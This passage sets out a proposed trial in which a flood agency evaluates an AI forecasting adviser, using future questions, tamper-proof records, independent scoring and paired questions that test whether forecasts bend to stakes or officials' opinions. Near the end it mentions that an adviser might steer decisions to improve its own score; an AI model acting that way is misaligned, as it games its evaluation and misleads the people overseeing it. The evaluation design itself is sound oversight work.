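Suppose a regional flood agency wants to know whether an AI adviser could help it decide when to put up barriers. It has ten sites on separate rivers, each with a 10% chance of flooding in any week. As before, the barriers cost 20 and prevent a loss of 100. The agency could run a trial for a year:

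1. The agency writes all 520 questions itself, one for each site and week. The adviser has to answer every question, and the developer can't change the model during the trial.
2. For each question, the adviser gives a probability, a recommendation and its reasons. The agency stores them where the developer can't edit them, and its staff still make every decision.
3. A separate office calculates Brier scores and decision-value scores from the river levels, using a published rule.
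4. Each week, the office gives copies of the adviser one question in two versions that differ only in the stakes or in the opinion of an official. It also asks related questions, such as whether at least one of two sites will flood, and checks the answers for contradictions.
5. Each week, reviewers grade the adviser's reasons for one randomly chosen question before the outcome is known. Half of them read the original and half read a reworded version with the same facts.
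6. The officials who will decide whether to keep the adviser see only its total scores until the trial ends. The agency then publishes everything.

The trial uses future floods because tests on past events can leak the answers. Paleka and colleagues show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that this can happen even when searches are restricted to earlier dates. The adviser also can't affect the river, so the assumption behind the decision-value score holds.

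The sites may share the same weather, so the 520 questions aren't fully independent. If one adviser's leads over another at different sites in the same week have a correlation of 0.1, and the weeks are independent, the questions are worth

520 / (1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 274

independent ones. That is just enough for Brier scores to distinguish an adviser whose signal is right 75% of the time from one who always says 10%, which takes about 240. The difference in their decision-value scores would be only about one standard error, so the agency should give the Brier scores more weight. The paired questions could also reveal whether the adviser's forecasts shift with the stakes or the official's opinion.

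The trial couldn't show how well the adviser predicts rare disasters, because measuring that would take far more questions. It also couldn't show whether the adviser would steer a decision that affected its score, or how it would behave once it had real authority. Good results would justify using this version of the adviser for ordinary floods at similar sites, with staff still making the decisions, but they would be very weak evidence that it could advise a government on a war.
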